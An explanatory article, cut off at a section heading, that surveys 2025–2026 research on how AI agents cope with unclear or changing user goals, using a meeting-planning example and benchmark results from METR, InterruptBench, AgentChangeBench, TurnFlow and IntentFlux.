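# AI Agents and Changing or Ambiguous Goals: Why Long Tasks Go Wrong When the Objective Moves

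## What does it mean for a goal to change or to be unclear?

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a web search or a hotel booking, and reading the result. The strongest agents can often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a working day or longer, if the request states every requirement at the start. Ordinary requests are often less complete. A manager may forget to mention a constraint, word it so that it can be read two ways, or send a correction after the agent has already spent money. Research on this problem, most of it from 2025 and 2026, measures how much worse agents do under these conditions than when they receive the same final request all at once.

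### How an agent works

A language model by itself only turns text into text. The software around it, called the harness, makes it an agent. On each round, the harness sends the model the user's request, general instructions, a description of the available tools and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model outputs an action, such as a call to a flight-search tool with a city and a date. The harness runs the call, adds the result to the record and sends the longer text back to the model. This loop continues until the model signals that the work is finished or the harness reaches a limit on time, text or number of calls.

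Unless the harness provides a separate memory, the model retains only the text record between rounds. The user's goal therefore exists for the model only as sentences in that record. An old instruction and the message that cancels it both stay there, perhaps hundreds of tool calls apart, and nothing marks the old instruction as canceled.

A model can also read only a limited amount of text at once, its context window, and long tasks overflow it. Many harnesses then use compaction, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested two harnesses that do this and pointed out that a shortened history can still contain both an old value and its replacement.

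### Why most benchmarks state the whole goal at the start

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. If a program does the scoring, somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as success, and the simplest approach is to tell the agent too. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known measure of long tasks, which uses tasks of this kind. Most of them involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes them as "self-contained and well-specified", which is meant to make them fair to the agents and to the people who attempt them for comparison.

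For most tasks METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, t. It then fits a logistic curve to each agent's results, which has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(b · log t − a))

where p(t) is the predicted chance of success and a and b are numbers fitted to that agent. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses one half, exp(a/b). It measures how hard a task the agent can do, in units of human working time. How long the agent itself runs is a different matter, and usually much shorter.

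On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report in The Decoder, gives the model's 50% horizon as at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people that long, and METR calls readings above 16 hours unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), appeared on 20 November. It includes much longer tasks and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

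The human completion times used to calculate METR's time horizons are uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recomputed the horizons to account for this uncertainty and found that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual testers would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, which METR (2026) estimated at 89 days for the period since 2024, changed by less than 10% in every variant. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) calculates that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier to achieve than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

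For changing goals, the kind of task tested matters more than the precision of METR's estimate. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's admission that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and less reliant on value judgments. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) adds that in real workplaces, what needs doing may be unclear and goals may change during a project.

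Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares the chart with figures from inside Google and OpenAI. At an 80% success rate, the chart gives Claude Mythos Preview about four hours. For real tasks, the figure was around nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so much of the remaining gap probably has causes other than vague requests. For instance, METR's testers take longer on each task because they lack the background an employee has. Measuring how much an unclear or changing goal hurts performance would take an experiment that varies only the goal, which this kind of comparison doesn't do.

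### Unclear goals and changing goals

Suppose that a company asks an agent to organise a staff meeting. Written as a set of requirements, the request is

G = {12 people, Lisbon, 12–14 May, at most €15,000, vegetarian menu}

The request is underspecified because it lacks information the agent needs, namely where the twelve people will be travelling from. It is also ambiguous, since "at most €15,000" might or might not include the flights. Both problems are there from the start, regardless of what happens later.

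A goal change happens after work has begun. The organiser can add, revise or retract a requirement, or switch to another task altogether, such as planning a customer event for the same 12 people. The organiser usually announces the change in a message, but sometimes nobody does. For example, if the shared participant list grows from 12 names to 14 without an announcement, an agent that read the list on Monday will learn of the change only by reading it again.

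Changing goals and unclear goals both differ from drift, in which an agent departs from its objective although the user has changed nothing. *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* (Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) also lists such drift separately from the failure to support users whose goals evolve. But researchers do not all use "drift" this way. Zhang and colleagues use "intent drift" when requirements that the user has replaced or withdrawn still influence the agent's final answer, which is a failure to follow a change the user did make.

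### The meeting as a series of edits

Zhang and colleagues write a goal as a set of short requirements and each change as an edit to the set. Add(g) puts g in, Delete(g) takes it out, and Replace(g, g′) takes out g and puts in g′. In the second week of planning, the organiser of the meeting sends three messages:

- Replace(Lisbon, Porto) gives {12 people, Porto, 12–14 May, at most €15,000, vegetarian menu}.
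- Delete(vegetarian menu) gives {12 people, Porto, 12–14 May, at most €15,000}.
- Add(step-free access) gives {12 people, Porto, 12–14 May, at most €15,000, step-free access}.

The last set is the active goal, G*. Lisbon and the vegetarian menu are now stale requirements, meaning that they are still in the agent's history but no longer in the goal. A booking in Lisbon violates G*, but a vegetarian dinner does not, because the organiser dropped that requirement without asking for meat. A vegetarian dinner does harm only if it uses up money or rules out a venue that would otherwise suit.

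Computing G* takes three lines. The harder part is the work that the agent finished before the messages arrived.

| Finished work | What it depends on | Status under G* |
|---|---|---|
| Flights to Lisbon | city, dates, number of people | wrong city; cancel or rebook |
| Deposit at a Lisbon hotel | city, dates, number of people | wrong city; any refund depends on the hotel's terms |
| Calendar entry for 12–14 May, no place given | dates, number of people | still valid |
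| Note: "€6,000 left for meals and rooms" | Lisbon prices | wrong, although it names no city |

The note about the remaining €6,000 is the easiest to miss, because a search of the history for "Lisbon" would not find it and the figure still looks usable. A clear revision can also make the goal less clear. If the hotel keeps the deposit, the €15,000 limit might have to cover the loss, or the organiser might have a fresh €15,000 for Porto. The original request didn't settle this because nobody had reason to ask until the city changed.

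### The user's intent as a hidden state

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, describe the agent's situation as a partially observable Markov decision process. This is a standard mathematical model of a decision-maker who acts step by step without seeing the true state of affairs, and who has to judge it from clues. Here the hidden state is the user's intent at turn t:

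Iₜ = (fₜ, Cₜ, Cₜʳᵉᵛ, yₜ)

The first entry, fₜ, is the task the user wants done. Cₜ is the list of its requirements with their current values, Cₜʳᵉᵛ is the part of that list the user has disclosed, and yₜ is the correct answer, which for a coding task is a set of tests. At each turn the user sends a message uₜ. The agent sees only that message and the history hₜ₋₁, which contains the earlier messages and the agent's past actions and their results. The agent then acts, the history grows, and the intent may change before the next message.

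An unclear goal means the agent lacks some of the hidden state's values, though the state itself may stay the same. When a goal changes, the state changes too, so a message that was good evidence last week can now point to the wrong city. Tack and colleagues distinguish three events. In a reveal, the user discloses an existing requirement, so Cₜʳᵉᵛ grows and Cₜ does not change. In a revision, the user gives a disclosed requirement a new value. In a switch, fₜ changes, and the requirements that the two tasks share carry over. None of these covers a user who withdraws a requirement, for which Zhang and colleagues' Delete is the better notation.

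The request for step-free access shows why an agent can find the distinction hard to draw. The organiser may have forgotten to mention that a colleague has always used a wheelchair, which makes the message a reveal. Or the colleague may have joined the company yesterday, in which case the goal has grown. The wording can be identical, and the agent has to find an accessible hotel either way. But a question on the first day of the task would have uncovered the requirement only if the organiser had forgotten to mention it.

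In the general theory of such processes, an ideal agent would hold a probability for every possible intent and revise all of them after each message:

bₜ(I) ∝ Σ_I′ P(uₜ | I′, I, hₜ₋₁) · P(I | I′) · bₜ₋₁(I′)

Here bₜ(I) is the probability, after message uₜ, that the user now wants I. The sum runs over everything the user might have wanted before, I′. Each term multiplies three probabilities: that the user wanted I′, that a user who wanted I′ would move to I, and that this message would follow such a move. An agent that assumes the goal is fixed in effect sets the second probability to zero whenever I differs from I′. Language models do not carry out this calculation explicitly, but it is a fair guide to what they have to get right. At every turn, the agent must work out whether the user is still asking for the same task, whether the new message corrects an earlier value or adds to it, and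 which requirements are still open. It must then use those answers to judge which finished work is still valid and whether an open point matters enough to ask about.

The model assumes that there is a definite intent to discover. Molinaro and colleagues give reasons to doubt this. People have some goals that they have never put into words, and they discover others only by acting. In a 2008 study they cite, by Bond and colleagues, people often left out objectives that they later recognised as important. If the organiser has never considered whether partners may come along, the hidden state contains no answer for the agent to discover. Asking would still be useful, because it would make the organiser decide.

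### How experiments measure the loss

The usual experiment gives the same model the same final task twice and scores both runs with the same grader. In the fully specified condition the agent gets the complete final request at the start. In the other run it gets a request with gaps, or one that changes along the way. Zhang and colleagues count a run as a success only if it earns full marks, and define the loss as

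loss = (share of successes when G* comes directly) − (share of successes when G* comes through edits)

If an agent correctly planned 60 of 100 meetings from the complete request and 40 from the edited one, its loss would be 20 percentage points. All eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a loss above zero.

The experimenter needs a correct answer to the final version of the goal, and writing new conversations with new answers takes a lot of work. Tack and colleagues avoid this work by building each conversation backwards. They take a problem and its grader from an existing benchmark, use the problem as the user's final request, and have a language model invent earlier versions of that request. For example, a user whose final request is about a restaurant in Brooklyn might have first asked about New York. Because every conversation ends with the original problem, the original grader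 still works. Using it, they found lower accuracy in nearly every pairing of model and benchmark.

A conversation in which the goal changes is also longer than one in which it doesn't, and length alone might hurt performance. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a control that states the final goal in the first message and then fills the same number of turns with confirmations that nothing has changed. Both research groups also ran an oracle condition, in which the experimenter gives the agent the correct current goal. Any performance loss that remains there can hardly come from a failure to work out what the user wants, though the old messages are still in the history and may distract the model.

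The simulated users in these experiments are more orderly than people. In the main experiments of Tack and colleagues, the user announces every change, often with a stock opening such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", and the grader looks only at the final turn. The dialogues of Zhang and colleagues are less regular, and an audit could recover the intended final goal from 95% of them, so a few failures may be due to the conversation rather than the agent. Most of the tasks also end in an answer, such as a number or a database query, which the agent can rewrite without losing anything once it has understood the change. By contrast, the company that paid a deposit at a Lisbon hotel would not get its money back even if the agent produced a flawless new plan for Porto.

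## How much worse do agents do when the user changes the request?

Research on this question began with *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), in which Philippe Laban and three colleagues took tasks that benchmarks give in a single message and spread the same information over several. The user's goal stayed the same throughout. In a July 2026 follow-up by Tack, Neville and Laban, the user also corrected earlier statements and moved on to different tasks. GPT-5.5's accuracy under these conditions fell from 99.0% to 80.5% on school mathematics problems and from 86% to 80% on software repairs.

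### How one request becomes seven messages

Tack and colleagues build each conversation backwards from a benchmark problem, using material generated by GPT-5.1. The model first splits the original request into a task and a list of conditions. It then makes up wrong values for some of the conditions, which the user will later correct. Finally, it invents earlier tasks that share some conditions with the final one and lead up to it.

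In one of the published samples, the task is to find how many women born before 1950 opened an account in the district of Sokolov. The user might first ask for a list of customers in Kladno, then limit it to women, then correct the district to Sokolov. Next the user might ask for the average balance instead of a list, limit it to people born before 1960, and correct the year to 1950. In the seventh message, the user would ask for a count instead of the average, without repeating any of the conditions. The agent would have to collect them from the second, third and sixth messages and leave out Kladno and 1960.

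This conversation has the same mix as Tack and colleagues' main experiment: two reveals, two revisions and two switches after the opening message. A scheduling program keeps the order sensible, for example by letting the user switch only after disclosing every condition of the current task. GPT-5.1 also checks that the conditions invented for the earlier tasks don't change the answer to the last one.

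### Losses on four benchmarks

Tack and colleagues ran nine models on 200 problems from GSM8K (school mathematics), 100 from BIRD-SQL (questions to turn into database queries), 100 from BrowseComp+ (search puzzles with several clues) and 50 from SWE-bench Verified (reported bugs in real open-source software, with tests that a fix must pass). Each cell below gives the percentage accuracy for the single complete request, then for the seven-message version.

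| Model | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
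| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

Accuracy fell in 35 of the 36 pairs. The mathematics problems are the easiest of the four sets, yet every model lost 16 to 22 percentage points on them. Losses on the database and search tasks were smaller on average, about 9 and 12 points, and varied more from model to model.

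A zero in the software column can mean that the agent ran out of tool calls, which is a real failure but a different one from repairing the wrong thing. The harness allowed 100 calls per user message, and several agents, including GPT-5.1, used them all before they had a repair. Tack and colleagues found that fewer than 4 in 100 of the calls ran or edited code, while the rest read or searched through files.

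The allowance also differed between models. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 hit the limit so often that Tack and colleagues raised it to 200 calls for them. DeepSeek V3.2 therefore had twice GPT-5.1's allowance when its score stayed at 76%. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points with the standard allowance. The set has 50 problems, so Gemini's drop amounts to one problem and GPT-5.5's drop from 86% to 80% amounts to three. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

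### Which changes do most damage

To separate the types of change, Tack and colleagues also ran two models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, on conversations that contained only some of them. These are the results for GPT-5.5, again in percent:

| Changes after the opening message | GSM8K | BIRD-SQL | BrowseComp+ | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (single complete request) | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
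| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| Two revisions, two switches | 84.5 | 68 | 54 | 80 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

On the mathematics and database problems, switching tasks lowered scores by far the most. Two corrected values lowered GPT-5.5's scores by only 2 or 3 points, while two switches lowered them by 11.5 and 15. GPT-5.1 similarly lost 11 and 13 points from switches and almost none from revisions. On the software tasks, GPT-5.1 still solved 62% after two revisions but none after two switches.

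A switch is harder because the agent must work out which earlier conditions still apply. In the Sokolov example, "women" applies to all three tasks, but a condition introduced for the average balance might not apply to the final count. On mathematics problems, models also did better immediately after a switch than when the user then revealed or revised something else. Models seem to have more trouble combining old and new conditions than noticing that the task has changed.

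The search puzzles don't fit the pattern. GPT-5.5 lost 19 points on them when the user revealed the clues bit by bit, but only 3 when the user switched tasks. The loss from switching may be small because the clues for an earlier puzzle concern the same subject as the final one, so an agent that keeps using them does little harm. This wouldn't explain the large loss from reveals, or why GPT-5.5 did better with all six changes than with two reveals. With 100 puzzles, some of these differences may be due to chance.

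Longer conversations alone did not cause the losses, at least on mathematics problems. GPT-5.1 scored 87.0% in a four-turn conversation with one change of each type. When Tack and colleagues extended the conversation to seven turns by adding messages that repeated what the user had already said, the model scored 87.5%. It scored 82.0% when the seven turns included two changes of each type.

At the end of each turn, GPT-5.1 also had to state what the user currently wanted, and another model compared its answer with the true goal. GPT-5.1 was right on 98% of these tracking questions after two reveals, 96% after two revisions, 89% after one switch and 82% after two switches. Its accuracy on the problems themselves after two switches was 87.0%, so mistakes about the goal were frequent enough to account for the whole loss in accuracy. Those mistakes might not all be the model's fault. The automatic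 checks confirm that the final request, written out in full, has the right answer, but they don't show that a person reading the seven messages would arrive at that request, and the experiment has no human comparison group.

For their oracle condition, Tack and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on the database questions and added the current task and all its valid conditions to each message after the first. With two switches, this raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, recovering two thirds of the loss relative to the 80% scored with a single complete request. The outdated messages may account for the other 5 points, which Zhang and colleagues examined more closely. A simpler version that only told the model to list the applicable conditions before answering also helped, but less.

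### Interrupting an agent during a web task

The user in these conversations waits for the agent to finish before sending the next message, but in ordinary use people also interrupt. Zou, Miao and colleagues tested this in *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026), using a benchmark called InterruptBench. (Zhang and colleagues' paper has almost the same title but is a separate study.) InterruptBench's 165 tasks take place on working copies of five kinds of website: a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, an online shop and the shop's management system. The agent clicks and types on these sites, and what it enters stays there.

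For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faulty first request and a later message that corrects it. In an addition, the first request lacks a detail; in a revision, it contains a wrong one; and in a retraction, it contains a restriction that the user later drops. Zou and colleagues reviewed all the requests and messages by hand. They first let the agent work on the faulty request to the end. In a second run, they replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue.

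The main measure is the share of tasks that the agent completes within k actions after the message:

SR(k) = (number of tasks with τᵢ ≤ k) / N

where τᵢ is the number of actions from the message to success on task i, and N is 165. For all three types of change the curve rises steeply over roughly the first ten actions and then flattens. After an addition, Claude Opus 4.5 had completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. An agent that hadn't succeeded fairly soon after the message was therefore unlikely to do so later.

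For comparison, Zou and colleagues also scored the runs without the message against the same final goal. The table shows how many of the 165 tasks the agents completed with and without the message.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 / 22 | 89 / 4 | 85 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 / 22 | 68 / 7 | 64 / 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 / 14 | 61 / 8 | 62 / 29 |
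| DeepSeek V3.1 | 49 / 19 | 43 / 3 | 49 / 27 |
| Qwen3 | 44 / 14 | 43 / 1 | 47 / 33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 14 | 29 / 4 | 32 / 21 |

Some tasks depend on the message more than others. Without it, an agent with a wrong date or product almost never reaches the right result, but an agent with one restriction too many often does, as Opus did in 50 cases. In those cases the extra restriction evidently made no difference to the result, or the agent ignored it, although Zou and colleagues had meant every message to be essential. With the message, each model did about equally well on all three types of change. This differs from the results of Tack and colleagues, but InterruptBench has no task switches, which hurt performance most in their experiment.

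Even the strongest model failed nearly half the tasks after receiving all the information it needed. Zou and colleagues did not test the agents with the full request given at the start, so it is unknown how many of those failures the interruption caused. The table therefore shows only how much the message improved the agents' results.

Zou and colleagues describe one of the failures in detail. The user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University takes longer, and the agent starts from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then says the journey begins at Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent notes the message but leaves the old starting point in the map's "From" field, so it reports times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changes the field and recalculates the route.

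Additions mostly increased the amount of text that the models generated. The number of actions changed by less than one on average, but output rose by 1,699 tokens (pieces of words) per task for Haiku, 671 for Sonnet, and only 138 for Opus. Most of the extra text came from tasks that the agent failed both with and without the message. Retractions often reduced the work. When the user lifted the unnecessary restriction, Opus took 12.1 actions on average instead of 20.2 and wrote about 1,060 fewer tokens. Revisions reduced Opus's work by about four actions and 785 tokens, but they added 1,146 tokens for Mistral Large 3.

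In a separate test, the first request had several faults of different types, and up to three messages corrected them one after another. Opus completed 5% of these tasks with no message, 21% after one, 36% after two and 42% after three. Most of this rise came from the agent getting information it had lacked. But Opus ended at 42% when it needed three messages, compared with 52–55% when it needed one. The tasks come from the same set, but the faulty requests differ, so this is only a rough indication that repeated corrections are harder to follow. DeepSeek V3.1 fell from 21.2% to 20.6% after the third message. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is one task.

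A more basic limit is that the messages never make finished work worthless, and none of the tasks involves a loss like the hotel deposit in Lisbon. Zou and colleagues call the messages "informational", meaning that the agent keeps its progress and learns something it can use. This may be why late messages did Opus no harm. It completed 47% of tasks when the message came after 20% of the actions and 57% when it came after 80%. Sonnet's completion rate fell from 47% to 42%. Zou and colleagues conclude that smaller models suffer more from late messages, but Haiku and DeepSeek have identical figures at three of the four positions in their table, which is probably a copying error.

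### Recovery time and repeated tool calls

Customers often make several requests in one customer service conversation. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) contains 315 tasks of this kind, 165 for a shop, 100 for an airline and 50 for a bank. A simulated customer works through a list of goals, such as proving their identity, checking transactions and disputing a charge. The customer moves on after a useful answer, after four turns on the same goal, or when the agent asks whether there is anything else. The customer doesn't withdraw earlier goals, so the agent rarely has to undo anything.

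Rana and colleagues count the turns from when the customer changes the goal to when the agent acknowledges the new goal, first uses a relevant tool, and achieves the goal. If the customer changes the goal at turn 10 and these events follow at turns 12, 13 and 15, the recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns. The researchers also calculate a recovery rate, the share of changes that the agent acknowledges without handing the customer to a human.

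On newly written airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%. On new shop tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 88.0%, Claude from 91.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash from only 53.5%. Rana and colleagues also report 48.6% for Gemini on the new airline tasks, but their detailed results list this as not assessed. All three models are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current agents perform.

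A high recovery rate doesn't mean the customer got what they wanted. On the new airline tasks, GPT-4o had the higher recovery rate, but Claude had the higher task score (69.9% against 59.5%, with partial credit). The rule for counting recoveries can also be too strict. In a published sample run, GPT-4o unlocks a customer's card, immediately tries to file the dispute the customer asks for next, gets an error and eventually transfers the customer to a human. This doesn't count as a recovery, even though the agent followed the change.

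Rana and colleagues also classed 591 of GPT-4o's 663 tool calls on the new shop tasks as redundant, or 89%, compared with 14% on the new airline tasks. About two thirds of the redundant shop calls were exact repeats within three turns. The rest were third or later calls to the same function, which could be reasonable if a customer asks about five orders. The results include no runs with a fixed goal, so they don't show how much of the repetition the goal changes caused.

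### When following the latest request is the mistake

An agent can also follow a change too readily. *TurnFlow* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in 490 ordinary chat conversations, without the tools or lasting actions of the other studies. The simulated user reacts to what the model writes. A language model then extracts evidence from the final reply, which passes or fails under fixed rules for each scenario.

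The models did well when requirements changed openly, with pass rates from 87% to 96% on such tasks. In one scenario, they help plan a dinner, and the user mentions that one guest no longer has to avoid dairy and that another, who is allergic to shellfish, can't come. A good final check of the menu no longer warns about dairy or shellfish but still catches the remaining restrictions. Tack and colleagues similarly found high tracking scores for reveals and revisions.

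Average pass rates were about 25% in two other categories. One is "scope creep", in which a modest project grows message by message until it is no longer feasible. For example, a bakery owner with two part-time employees starts with a small partnership with a café and ends up asking for a rollout plan that includes daily deliveries, a staffed counter, catering, an online store and subscription boxes. To pass, the model has to point out that the bakery can't do all this. The average pass rate was 24.6%, and the best model, Kimi-K3, reached 44.3%.

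The other is "goal shift", with an average of 24.95%. In one scenario, a graduate asks whether a plan to win eight social-media clients within three months is viable. The model raises doubts about the workload and the price. The graduate then says they are ready to walk into the first shop this week and asks if there is anything else to think about. A model that offers tips for the sales pitch fails, because it should have gone back to the unanswered question of whether the plan works. Despite its name, the category doesn't test whether a model can follow a new goal. Kimi-K3 passed 54.4% of these scenarios. GPT-5.5, which had the highest score on openly changing requirements, passed 12.3%.

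Chen and colleagues checked whether the failures came from spreading the information over many turns. They took conversations that a model from an earlier panel had consistently failed and put all the user's facts and the final question into a single prompt. This turned 81% of the failures into passes in the category with the dinner, 34% in scope creep, and only 1 of 64 in goal shift. The low goal-shift scores therefore mostly reflect how rarely models challenge a user who has already moved on, rather than models losing track of the user's messages. The scores also depend on where Chen and colleagues drew the line between helping and objecting. Three reviewers judged 100 of the scenarios and, by majority vote, accepted 87 on every criterion.

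In one of their side experiments, models passed 43.5% of 200 matched cases when a template supplied the user's facts and 36.5% when the simulated user responded to what the model had written. Tack and colleagues mostly used templates, so if the difference carries over to their tasks, their conversations were somewhat easier than they would have been with a user who reacts.

### Do newer models lose less?

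Tack and colleagues found that newer OpenAI models do not steadily lose fewer points when the request changes. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 respectively, the loss was 16, 16 and 18.5 points on mathematics problems, 6, 16 and 9 on database questions, and 15, 3 and 8 on search puzzles. The loss shrank with each model only on the software tasks, where GPT-5.1's score of zero was partly because it ran out of tool calls. Scores on the complete request rose or held steady, so the newer models often still score higher when the request changes.

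More reasoning before each answer didn't help much either. GPT-5.1 scored 82.0% with reasoning and 83.0% without on the changing mathematics problems, and 66% with reasoning and 64% without on the database questions. Very small models may lose more when the request changes. GPT-5.4 and its two smaller versions, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, did about equally well on the mathematics problems when given the complete request. When the request changed, GPT-5.4 and mini lost similar amounts, but nano, the smallest, lost considerably more.

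There are few results for the newest models. TurnFlow includes DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, released in September 2026, which passed 52.9% of all scenarios and ranked third of nine models. None of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, so their figures can't be taken as the limit of what current agents can do.

Tack and colleagues tried the more direct approach of training a model on changing requests. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, for fewer than 50 steps on mathematics conversations built in the same way as their test, rewarding it only for a correct final answer. Its accuracy on changing requests rose from 64% to 76%, compared with 95% on complete requests.

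## Why do withdrawn and replaced requirements keep doing damage?

When an organiser moves a meeting from Lisbon to Porto, the agent's history still contains both cities. Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, IntentFlux, to measure how much harm such outdated details do. On its hardest conversations, eight models got 18% to 26% of the tasks fully right, compared with 58% to 64% when the same final request came in a single message. The outdated details are a likely cause of this gap, but the length of the conversations may also contribute, because an agent can fail in a long conversation without obeying anything outdated.

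### How IntentFlux plants old requirements

IntentFlux takes its tasks from seven existing benchmarks. The agent has to write code, solve school mathematics problems, write database queries, describe tables, write summaries or call software functions with the right values. Zhang and colleagues add two kinds of misleading detail to each task's requirements. A variant is a wrong value that the user later replaces, such as Java in a request that ends up asking for Python. A decoy is an extra requirement that the user later withdraws.

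Zhang and colleagues kept a decoy only if obeying it changes the grade. Suppose a user asks for a list of customers over 18 and then drops the age limit. If every customer in the database is over 18, an agent that wrongly keeps the limit still produces the right list, so the decoy would be useless as a test. With the rule, obeying a decoy affects the score, but a particular failure can't be attributed to the decoy from the score alone, since an agent can also fail for other reasons.

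The easy, medium and hard conversations allow up to one, three and five variants per requirement, respectively. The same limits apply to decoys. The actual numbers are lower because not every false lead fits every task. Easy conversations average 0.95 variants and 0.61 decoys, while hard ones average 2.24 and 2.50. In the last message, the simulated user asks for the answer without repeating any requirements. The table gives the percentage of 125 tasks that each model got fully right.

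| Model | Single complete request | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.2 | 34.4 | 24.0 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4 | 36.8 | 37.6 | 20.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63.2 | 38.4 | 32.0 | 26.4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 57.6 | 36.8 | 30.4 | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.8 | 37.6 | 26.4 | 22.4 |
| HY3 | 59.2 | 32.8 | 30.4 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 64.0 | 44.8 | 31.2 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 59.2 | 28.8 | 24.0 | 23.2 |

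Even in the easy conversations, every model scored at least 19 percentage points lower than it did with the complete request. The scores for the complete request look low mainly because the scoring is strict. Of the 125 tasks, 42 ask for a table description or a summary, which the graders mark on a continuous scale, and only a perfect mark counts as a success here. Gemini 3.5 Flash never got a perfect mark on these tasks, even with the complete request. It solved 79 of the other 83 tasks with the complete request and 33 in the hard conversations.

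### Are long conversations to blame?

For Qwen3.5-122B, conversation length seems to explain only a small part of the losses. Easy conversations average 13 turns and hard ones 37, so Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of length with an equal-length control in which the goal never changes. Counting partial credit, the model scored 0.778 on the single request, 0.734 on the control and 0.469 when the goal changed. The user wrote a similar amount in both long versions, about 13,200 characters in the control and 14,600 in the conversations with changes.

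Length therefore explains at most 0.044 of the 0.309 drop, and that part comes entirely from the mathematics problems. The control scored 0.667 on those problems, the same as the conversations with changes, while the single request scored 0.952. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model committing to an answer too early. However, there were only 21 mathematics problems, and Tack and colleagues found no such effect when they padded conversations for GPT-5.1 on problems from the same benchmark.

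In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) also found that errors don't simply build up with every turn. They had three open models play customers in service conversations and compared the models' word probabilities with GPT-4.1's. The difference levelled off after a while, and reminders of the goal reduced it. The customers' goals stayed fixed, but in a second experiment a user asks for a formal text and then for a more conversational one. Dongre and colleagues measured drift from the original goal, so following the new request would count as an error.

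Some of the gap between 0.734 and 0.469 may come from spreading the requirements over several messages rather than from changing them. The equal-length control gives all the requirements in one message, whereas a changing conversation can add them one at a time. Earlier experiments found that spreading out a request lowers scores even if the user never changes anything. To separate the two causes, Zhang and colleagues would need a third kind of conversation, in which the user reveals the requirements gradually and never replaces or withdraws one.

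### Knowing the goal and acting on it

In their oracle condition, Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-122B the correct goal just before it answered, to separate identifying the active goal from acting on it. They also tested their own harness, StateForge, which has to identify the active goal from the conversation.

| What the agent receives | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Conversation with changes | 0.367 |
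| The same conversation and StateForge's estimate of the active goal | 0.467 |
| The same conversation and the correct active goal | 0.549 |
| Single complete request | 0.778 |

These conversations are of medium difficulty and come from a different run than the 0.469 above, so their results aren't comparable with that figure. In this table, the changes reduce performance by 0.411 points. Supplying the correct goal restores 0.182 of those points, or 44%, and leaves 0.229 unrecovered. Part of the loss also remained in a similar test on GPT-5.5 by Tack and colleagues.

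The 44% is probably too high an estimate of the damage from getting the goal wrong, because a reminder just before the answer might also help an agent that had understood the goal all along. Zhang and colleagues' test with live tools suggests this. The agent fully solved 19% of tasks when it got the complete request at the start, but 31% when the goal changed and it received the correct version at the end, so the reminder must have done more than undo the harm from the changes.

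### What StateForge removes when Lisbon becomes Porto

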